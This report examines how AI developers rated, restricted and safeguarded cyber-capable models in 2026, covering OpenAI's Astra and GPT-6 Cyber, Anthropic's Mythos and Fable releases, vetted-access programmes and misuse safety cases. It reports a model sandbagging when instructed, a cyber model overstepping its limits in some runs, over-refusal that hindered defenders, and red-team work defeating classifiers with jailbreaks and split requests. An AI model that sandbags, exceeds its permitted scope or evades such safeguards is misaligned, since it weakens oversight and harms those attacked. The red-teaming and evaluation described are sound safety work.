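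Astra did this under instruction, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag but not that it does so unprompted. Sandbagging also cannot explain a high score, so it is irrelevant to Astra's cybersecurity rating. It matters more when a model stays below a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, and a deliberately low score could make such a rating understate the model's capability.

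### Two ratings that did not prevent release

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. The rating required safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI considered the ones it had sufficient. Programmers were therefore already using a model treated as High when Anthropic announced two months later that it would withhold Mythos Preview.

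The Critical level seemed much more likely to keep a model off the market. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use in which the model could act through tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

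OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, after tests that included a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them so that it could run commands on a computer when someone opened a prepared web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), announced that a limited set of organisations would get access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version could review code for security problems but blocked requests to create exploits. Axios' *OpenAI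 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders later through Daybreak Blue, part of its verification programme.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor stops a task in Codex, the user may have to review the model's action before the work continues. Programmers got most of the model's abilities within days of its Critical rating, but only the testers could use the abilities that led to that rating.

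It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required a halt to development until the company had specified a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused the work that failed its new controls but let other work on Astra continue. In its post of 1 September, it said safeguards for such a model must prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model.

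On a strict reading, the full halt never happened, because OpenAI wrote the missing standard while it was already developing the model. This reading seems closer to the text, because OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. On the day of the rating, the link in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the announcement of the April 2025 version. A more generous reading could accept what OpenAI wrote as the missing standard and the August controls as its first version. OpenAI did delay Astra and accepted real tradeoffs to make it safer.

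Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. No new edition appears to have come out by early December. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported on 29 October that OpenAI had revised the Model Spec, a separate document about how its models should behave. On 5 November, according to CNA, OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI has therefore released models with this rating both broadly and narrowly.

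### Who checks the company

One objection to all these policies is that developers write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision on every release, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

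Outsiders cannot be sure whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, weeks before the first model came near the Critical level. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Commercial interests could distort the ratings in either direction. A company might avoid a high rating because it causes delay and expense, or seek one because it advertises an unusually powerful product, especially if the company can release most of that product anyway.

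Defenders of the policies answer that a published threshold gives outsiders something to check, as Astra's rating shows. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems and exploits of every severity, while the evidence OpenAI described publicly covers one browser, one operating system and two previously unknown flaws in V8. OpenAI either had more evidence than it described or applied the definition cautiously. In either case, it does not seem to have stretched the definition to keep Astra's rating down. Outsiders could not have made this comparison if the definition were secret. Because both companies had published the earlier versions of their policies, readers can also see that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and that OpenAI's update did not come before its first Critical model.

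Outsiders can compare a rating with its definition, but they cannot repeat the tests without access to a version of the model with few safeguards. They also cannot enforce a voluntary policy or stop the company from changing it. Laws may change this somewhat. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

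Independent testing addresses the problem more directly, since a developer cannot make a test easier if someone else designs it. But the tester still depends on the developer for access and time. Before Astra's release, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model could evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model would have used tools, as it does in a coding assistant.

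## Giving vetted users access first: what it achieves and what it shows

Whatever a company concludes from its tests, it can give a dangerous model to defenders before anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both justify this as a head start. Anthropic wrote in August that Project Glasswing, through which it shares Mythos models with selected organisations, gave defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes the same case for its own programme. The argument has four premises:

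- Defenders use the model to find flaws that they would otherwise have missed.
- Developers fix those flaws, and users install the fixes.
- Attackers have no equally capable model in the meantime.
- The delay costs the people who have to wait less than it saves.

Finding flaws achieves little if nobody fixes them, and a fix is less useful if attackers have already exploited the flaw. Even if giving vetted users a head start succeeds, the benefit may not justify delaying access for everyone else.

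### Finding the flaws

On 22 May, about six weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

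Outsiders cannot check the total. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing details of an unfixed flaw would put users at risk. That is a good reason for now, but it will no longer apply once users have installed the fixes, when Anthropic has promised to publish much more.

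Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides better evidence, because other people checked some of the results. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%) and 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). About one report in eleven was wrong, and more than a quarter described a real flaw but overstated its severity. At the same rates, the 6,202 reports would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That estimate would be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

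Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that many generally available models can already find large numbers of them. In a later Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, described by Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Mythos Preview had earlier shown a much larger lead over Opus 4.6 at turning Firefox flaws into working exploits. Defenders could probably have found many of the flaws without a restricted model, and the restriction may matter more for keeping attackers from turning flaws into exploits.

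### Fixing them

By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97 of the vulnerabilities, or about 6%. Coopersmith (2026) shared these figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

Maintainers seem to have fixed the most serious flaws first. By Anthropic's count, they had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them (14%). That leaves 22 fixes among the other 1,066 reported flaws (about 2%).

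The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also puts the fixes at less than 1% of everything found. This comparison is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and the 97 fixes exclude those that partners made in their own products, such as Mozilla's 271.

Anthropic says the number is low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do the work were already overloaded. Before each report, a researcher normally has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check that nobody has fixed it, and write an explanation. The maintainer then has to design a fix, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

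Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than volunteer projects. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, its customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. A head start therefore helps a company with paid engineers more than it helps a volunteer project, even if both receive equally good reports.

A fix protects people only once they install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. An attacker could use it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but devices with an old copy of the library stay vulnerable until they get an update, and the fix gives attackers a clue about where to look.

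By convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. A flaw discovered on 22 May could therefore have stayed unpublished until 20 August. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public on 9 June, when many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were probably still unfixed. From then on, vetted users' head start depended partly on Fable 5's safeguards.

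### How long attackers stay behind

When a company withholds its model, attackers can still use someone else's. Open-weight models are the most worrying alternative because nobody can switch them off. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. Organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June would have had only two to five months, including setup time, before attackers caught up. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after its April announcement.

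A lag in test scores is only a rough guide to the time defenders have. A weaker model may be enough to attack a poorly protected company, and a model that matches the frontier on short tests may still fail in a long operation. Defenders may also have access to a stronger model, but it's of little use to them if it refuses the work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

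General release can also shorten the lag by making distillation (training one model on another's answers) easier. Anthropic says groups do this to Claude without permission on an industrial scale. The resulting copy can have some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reports that its techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data these groups collected by 90% to 99%. Giving a model only to vetted organisations makes copying harder to start, because outsiders cannot collect its answers.

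Early access may still help defenders after attackers get similar models. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said each generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, but Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. An attacker who gets a model like Mythos Preview will therefore find fewer bugs in Firefox than Mozilla did in April, though one with a newer model than Mozilla has used may find bugs that Mozilla missed.

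### The price of waiting

Nobody has measured whether the delay did more good than harm. It may have prevented attacks, but attacks that did not happen are hard to count. It also held back work that programmers could have done with a better model and left out defenders who could have stopped some attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and prevent a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Banks without access to the model faced similar fraud.

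Each extra week of limiting access to vetted users is worth most while developers are quickly fixing serious flaws and attackers have no comparable model. It is worth much less once the remaining fixes depend on overworked volunteers, or once attackers have an equally good model.

The release of Fable 5 also meant that the restrictions held back fewer people, though vetted users kept part of their head start. Most programmers could now use the model, while Anthropic still tried to block exploit development. Those still waiting for full access were mainly security specialists outside the programme. This makes a long restriction on exploit development much easier to justify than withholding the whole model.

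### How the companies choose users

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing based on how much harm an attack on their software could do. In June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

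In the verification programmes, users apply instead. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two since 10 August.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company asks for | What approved users can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
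| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, for up to 25 users | Stricter device security and an in-depth review with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
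| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | Identity verification, account security, legal attestations | Code review, finding flaws, checking fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations doing authorised advanced research | The same kinds of check | Vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing |

Anthropic asks for more evidence when the work is more dangerous. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers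 sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what they intend to do. Organisations also attest to many of their own security controls, so a careless one could claim protections it doesn't have. An honest company may employ someone dishonest, which is presumably why Red Team Access requires background checks.

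Anthropic therefore continues to monitor users after approving them. Members must let it retain their data unless they have an exemption, and by default people review the warnings its automated systems raise. For its newest models, the safeguards also look for patterns across several requests, because an attacker can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove a member who uses the model to serve customers without separate approval. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

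Approval for security work does not lift the biology safeguards. Scientists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, through which Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2. The product page gives no admission criteria for that programme, so outsiders can't tell whether its checks are as strict as those for security work.

OpenAI's two tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that screen security requests, but the model still refuses many requests because of its training. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login check or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. A researcher who needs a working exploit therefore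 gains almost nothing from Blue, although it may help with ordinary defence.

Since 1 September, individuals in Daybreak have had to log in with hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a user's identity. OpenAI also monitors members and limits them to approved uses. Its announcement of the tiers does not give the grounds for removing a member.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduces a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI staged access even among customers it had already vetted. According to CNA, selected Daybreak Red customers got the model first, and OpenAI planned to open it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. On 5 November, OpenAI also made the older GPT-5.6-Cyber available to every Red customer.

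IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes additional controls. API requests must come from approved networks by default, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to use the model. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do, and limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, which Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped them develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system; 588 of these were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. An attacker with the same model could presumably search for vulnerabilities at a similar cost.

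Reports disagree about the fixes. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, says the software's owners had patched all the vulnerabilities. CNA reported that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. CNA's account is more specific and seems more likely, since maintainers have to review a proposed patch before accepting it. But sending a patch with the report saves them some of the work that slowed the fixes in May.

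### What a quiet partner stage proves

If 200 vetted users had a model for several months and none of them misused it, that would be weak evidence that the model is safe to release, even if the 200 were a random sample of the public.

If each user independently has a probability *p* of misusing the model, the probability that none of the 200 does so is (1 − *p*)^200. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1.49%, which is the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no misuse. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of users, which gives 3/200, or 1.5%.

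A misuse rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 misusers among a million users. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but seeing no misuse in the first stage would not rule out 15,000. To lower the upper bound to 100 misusers in a million, the company would have to see no misuse among 30,000 users.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices all misuse. If it would catch only half the misusers, the bound doubles to 3%, or 30,000 people in a million. Detection is especially uncertain if a member runs the model's exploits on its own machines, where the developer may see nothing.

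Even the weaker bound does not apply to the public, because Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members for their trustworthiness. The project had roughly 200 member organisations after its June expansion, picked because they had a lot to lose from cyberattacks. They have contracts, reputations and security staff. A general release also reaches people who sign up because they want to attack someone, and the members' behaviour is poor evidence of how those people would behave.

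Suppose, for illustration, that the partner stage would pass without misuse 99% of the time if general release were safe and 98% of the time if it were dangerous, because vetted partners hardly ever misuse a model. A stage without misuse would then multiply the odds that release is safe by 99/98, or about 1.01, which would barely change anyone's mind. Misuse by a partner would be much stronger evidence that release is dangerous, because the company would have found a problem even among the people it trusted most.

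The product also differs, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview with classifiers that did not block anything, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depends on blocking. Partners with permission to do security work had little reason to look for a way around the safeguards. Members of the public may have a strong reason to, and if one finds a universal jailbreak, thousands of others can use it. Cases of misuse would then not be independent of each other, although the calculation assumes they are. A developer has to test the blocks separately, with people who are trying to defeat them.

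Opening the verification programmes to more people narrows the gap somewhat. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If 3,000 of them used a model without misusing it, and OpenAI would have noticed any misuse, the bound on misuse by people like them would be 0.1%. That would be useful evidence for admitting more security professionals, but it would be little evidence about anonymous subscribers.

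### What the partners can reveal

The partner stage is much better at showing what a model can do in real work. Before Mythos Preview's release to partners, Anthropic had its own tests and a few from outsiders. Within weeks of the release, Mozilla was fixing hundreds of real vulnerabilities, and Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems. Such evidence can also be a reason for caution, since an attacker could use the same skill.

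Partners also find out how often the model is wrong. Cloudflare's team judged that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. But checks on the open-source scan found that many reports overstated severity, which maintainers can take into account when planning their work. Anthropic's safeguards raise false alarms too. Its classifiers ran on partners' requests without blocking them, so the company could see how much legitimate security work they would have blocked.

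Complaints from vetted users can lead to changes in the next model. Security researchers faced persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, which raised the completion rate to 95.0%.

Long use across many systems can also reveal reliability problems that a company's tests miss. According to IBTimes Australia, GPT-5.6-Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of graded runs when it had no deployment safety instructions, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. Partners can find out whether the lower rate holds on real networks, where it may be less obvious which systems the model is allowed to access.

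Finally, the partner stage shows how much work the model creates for other people. A laboratory test can count the vulnerabilities a model finds, but not the weeks volunteers then spend on them. By June, Anthropic planned to shift its support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. If it had first learned about the shortage of maintainers after an unrestricted release, attackers might have been working through the same backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities.

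### Small firms and volunteer maintainers

Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect favours large organisations. A regional hospital or a small software firm will rarely qualify, although it may have fewer people to defend it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have also faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

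The companies reply that fixing widely used software protects everyone who depends on it. A small firm whose website runs on Linux benefits from a kernel fix without using the model, as long as it installs the update. This argument is fairly strong for shared software, but it doesn't apply to code the firm wrote itself, because no Glasswing partner will look at that code.

For such code, the companies offer the model's results through other firms. Companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's models into security products and services. In the managed services OpenAI describes, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the results. A small firm can benefit without passing checks itself, but it has to pay for the service and trust the provider.

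OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources. Individual maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even if they need a working exploit to understand a flaw.

Maintainers may be shorter of time than of access. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a project with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review the findings and help write the fixes. This seems better suited to the problem than giving volunteers a stronger bug finder. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers. It pays out the fund in Claude credits, which recipients can use to produce more patches but not to pay volunteers to review them.

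## The safety case for opening a restricted model to everyone

Small firms and volunteer maintainers would not need special programmes if the developer could safely open the model to everyone. To justify that step, the developer needs a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written safety cases for their own systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

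A safety case starts with a claim, for example that opening a model to all subscribers will add no more than a stated amount to annual damage from cyberattacks. It also describes the setting, because a model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. For example, a chatbot can only give an attacker advice, but a coding assistant can run the commands. The developer divides the claim into smaller claims that people can check and supplies evidence for each. A good safety case also lists the remaining doubts, so that readers know which new findings should change the decision.

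### Why the argument has to rest on safeguards

The simplest safety case, which researchers call an inability case, is that the model cannot do the harm. If a model fails every test of exploit writing, even with its safeguards off and skilled people helping it, the developer can release it without proving that the safeguards work. If the model can do the harm, the developer has to show that the safeguards will keep people from using that ability.

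A company that restricted a model because of its hacking ability can hardly argue that the model lacks that ability. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, wrote a working exploit for known Firefox flaws in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model until then, succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

Part of the safety case can still rest on what the model is unable to do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on an attack against a simulated network with some basic defences, which no model it has tested has completed. But Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23, so a slightly better model might finish. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which is for models that still need people to complete large operations, but added safeguards anyway.

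Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. This holds only while the classifiers work, because anyone who gets past them reaches the same weights as a Mythos 5 user. So although the conclusion can sound like an inability case, it depends on the safeguards rather than on a limit in the model's capabilities.

### A worked example from 2025

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could make the argument. It follows five steps that the AI Security Institute recommends. The developer states which attackers and harms it is worried about, describes its safeguards, tests them, plans how to keep testing them after release, and combines the results into a safety case.

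The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a representative set of requests that such a person would make. The developer then pays a red team to attack the safeguards and records how long they take to get each request answered. Instead of banning testers, which would interrupt their work, the developer tells them when it would have banned them. It then adds the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a second team measures.

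The authors use these times to estimate the expected harm per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer estimates *R* with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

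An unprotected assistant raises *p*(*t*) because it speeds up attackers' progress. Safeguards delay that progress. If an attacker gets *Q* answers a day from an unprotected model, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards for those answers adds *E*(*r*) days, so with safeguards the attacker needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model has a 10% chance of success after 30 days, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days. If 20 of 100 would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only 2 would persist for 90, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 2 to 0.2. Breakable safeguards can therefore prevent most of the harm, as long as breaking them takes longer than most attackers will persist.

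Hacking is a difficult case for this method. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attempt takes at least two weeks, and warn that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm or when there are many ways to cause it. A coding assistant might write an exploit in one session, and there are many kinds of cyberattack. Professional criminals may also persist much longer than novices. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so it is mainly useful here for showing what a developer would have to measure.

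A safety case also has to stay correct after release. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), researchers who write safety cases for AI alignment rarely give enough thought to using them throughout a system's life, which established practice requires. The hypothetical developer in the 2025 example does better because it keeps attacking its safeguards after release and has to repair them or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a set threshold.

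### Five premises for a coding assistant

A developer that wants to open a restricted model to every user of a coding assistant has to support five premises. For Fable 5, much of the outside evidence concerns only one of them, how well the safeguards resist attack.

| Premise | Evidence from outside Anthropic | Evidence from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards cover the dangerous requests | Some comments from hired testers | Tests of hacking ability with the classifiers on |
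| They withstand determined attempts to defeat them | Tests by the UK institute and several firms, and a bug bounty | Tests with an automated attacker |
| The developer closes remaining weaknesses before many people use them | A weakness that Amazon researchers found | The repair and its measured success |
| It notices harmful work split over many sessions or accounts | No test results | A description of its monitoring |
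| The benefit outweighs the remaining risk | Customers' reports of faster work | A judgement, without an estimate of the harm |

### Covering the dangerous requests

Fable 5 has two layers of cyber classifiers. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity. If the probe finds something suspicious, a second AI system reviews the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts through tools, because these make widespread abuse possible.

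When Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations with the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In a coding assistant, the model might therefore read a good deal of the target's code before the classifiers block it.

Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these evaluations, so the results show only that the classifiers recognise attacks that users make no effort to hide. Classifiers need to do this, but a real attacker would probably claim to be debugging, or ask for one small piece at a time.

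Coverage also depends on what Anthropic counts as dangerous. In a post on the safeguards, Anthropic says the classifiers should block activities including ransomware, penetration testing, exploit development, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. The classifiers should allow ordinary debugging and fixing known flaws, though they sometimes block these too. Online fraud without malware is outside the cyber classifiers' scope, although separate classifiers may block some of it. A safety case that relies on these classifiers should therefore not be presented as covering every crime someone could commit with a coding assistant.

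The boundary between allowed and blocked requests also moves as other models improve. Once several public models can find a certain kind of flaw, blocking Fable from finding it protects nobody and hinders defenders. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 allows some vulnerability discovery in source code. Anthropic needs new evidence each time it allows more. Help Net Security reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's even though they block fewer requests.

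### Withstanding determined attempts to defeat them

Many jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards for only one task, unlike a universal jailbreak. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced that external testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing under a bug bounty that paid for successful attacks.

Details in the system card make this result less impressive. Participants in Anthropic's public competition made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, because Fable 5 was not yet public. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that each worked for a single task, both among the simpler tasks. In a private competition, participants made 2,000 attempts against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded.

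If Anthropic's estimate is right, the average public attempt took about 36 seconds. Many were probably small variations on earlier ones, so 100,000 attempts may have tested far fewer ideas. Participants also could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Real attackers can do both. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires testers to have at least the resources of the attackers they represent, and the bounty did not meet that condition.

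The AI Security Institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, using manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

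The institute had little time and had to adapt its methods, so it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. The result is still worrying because Anthropic says it expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and the institute made considerable progress in two or three. Anthropic would have had a much better basis for its decision if it had waited for the institute to finish.

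The hired testers' results were mixed:

- Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. Adapting an earlier attack to the launch configuration took five days. The firm found no universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. It reported that the classifiers recognised the overall pattern of an attack as well as suspicious words.
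- ALICE completed none of its tasks, but found that the classifiers were inconsistent on borderline requests.
- An unnamed partner tried harmful single requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

The results from the unnamed partner and the institute are compatible because the partner tried techniques anyone could look up, while the institute developed its own. Fable 5's safeguards seem to stop people who copy a known attack, but a skilled team can get further in a few days.

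Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. It had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short hacking task, and it could divide the task into smaller pieces or start again after a block. The same attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic attributes the 5% partly to some of the tasks being simple.

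Other developers' safeguards have also failed under expert attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at the AI Security Institute got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that defeating the best safeguards now takes longer, more sophisticated attacks. But the UK government's summary of that report adds that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

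This premise has the best independent support of the five, but only in a weak form. The tests show that Fable 5's safeguards are hard to defeat, but not how hard they would be for a well-funded criminal group with several weeks to try. Anthropic writes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make attacks slow and costly enough to catch them before they are widely used. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company can fix a weakness.

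### Closing weaknesses before wide use

The expected harm from a weakness depends on how many people use it each day, how much harm each does, and how many days it stays open. Suppose ten people use a jailbreak and each causes an average of $1,000 in damage per day. The table compares a constant group of ten with a group that doubles every week as people share the jailbreak.

| Days until closure | Harm if ten people use it throughout | Harm if the number doubles every week |
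|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 7 | $70,000 | $96,000 |
| 14 | $140,000 | $288,000 |
| 30 | $300,000 | $1.78 million |

If the number of people using the jailbreak stays the same, leaving the weakness open for 30 days does 30 times as much harm as leaving it open for one. If the number doubles every week, it does about 178 times as much. A quick repair is therefore most valuable when attackers can easily share the jailbreak.

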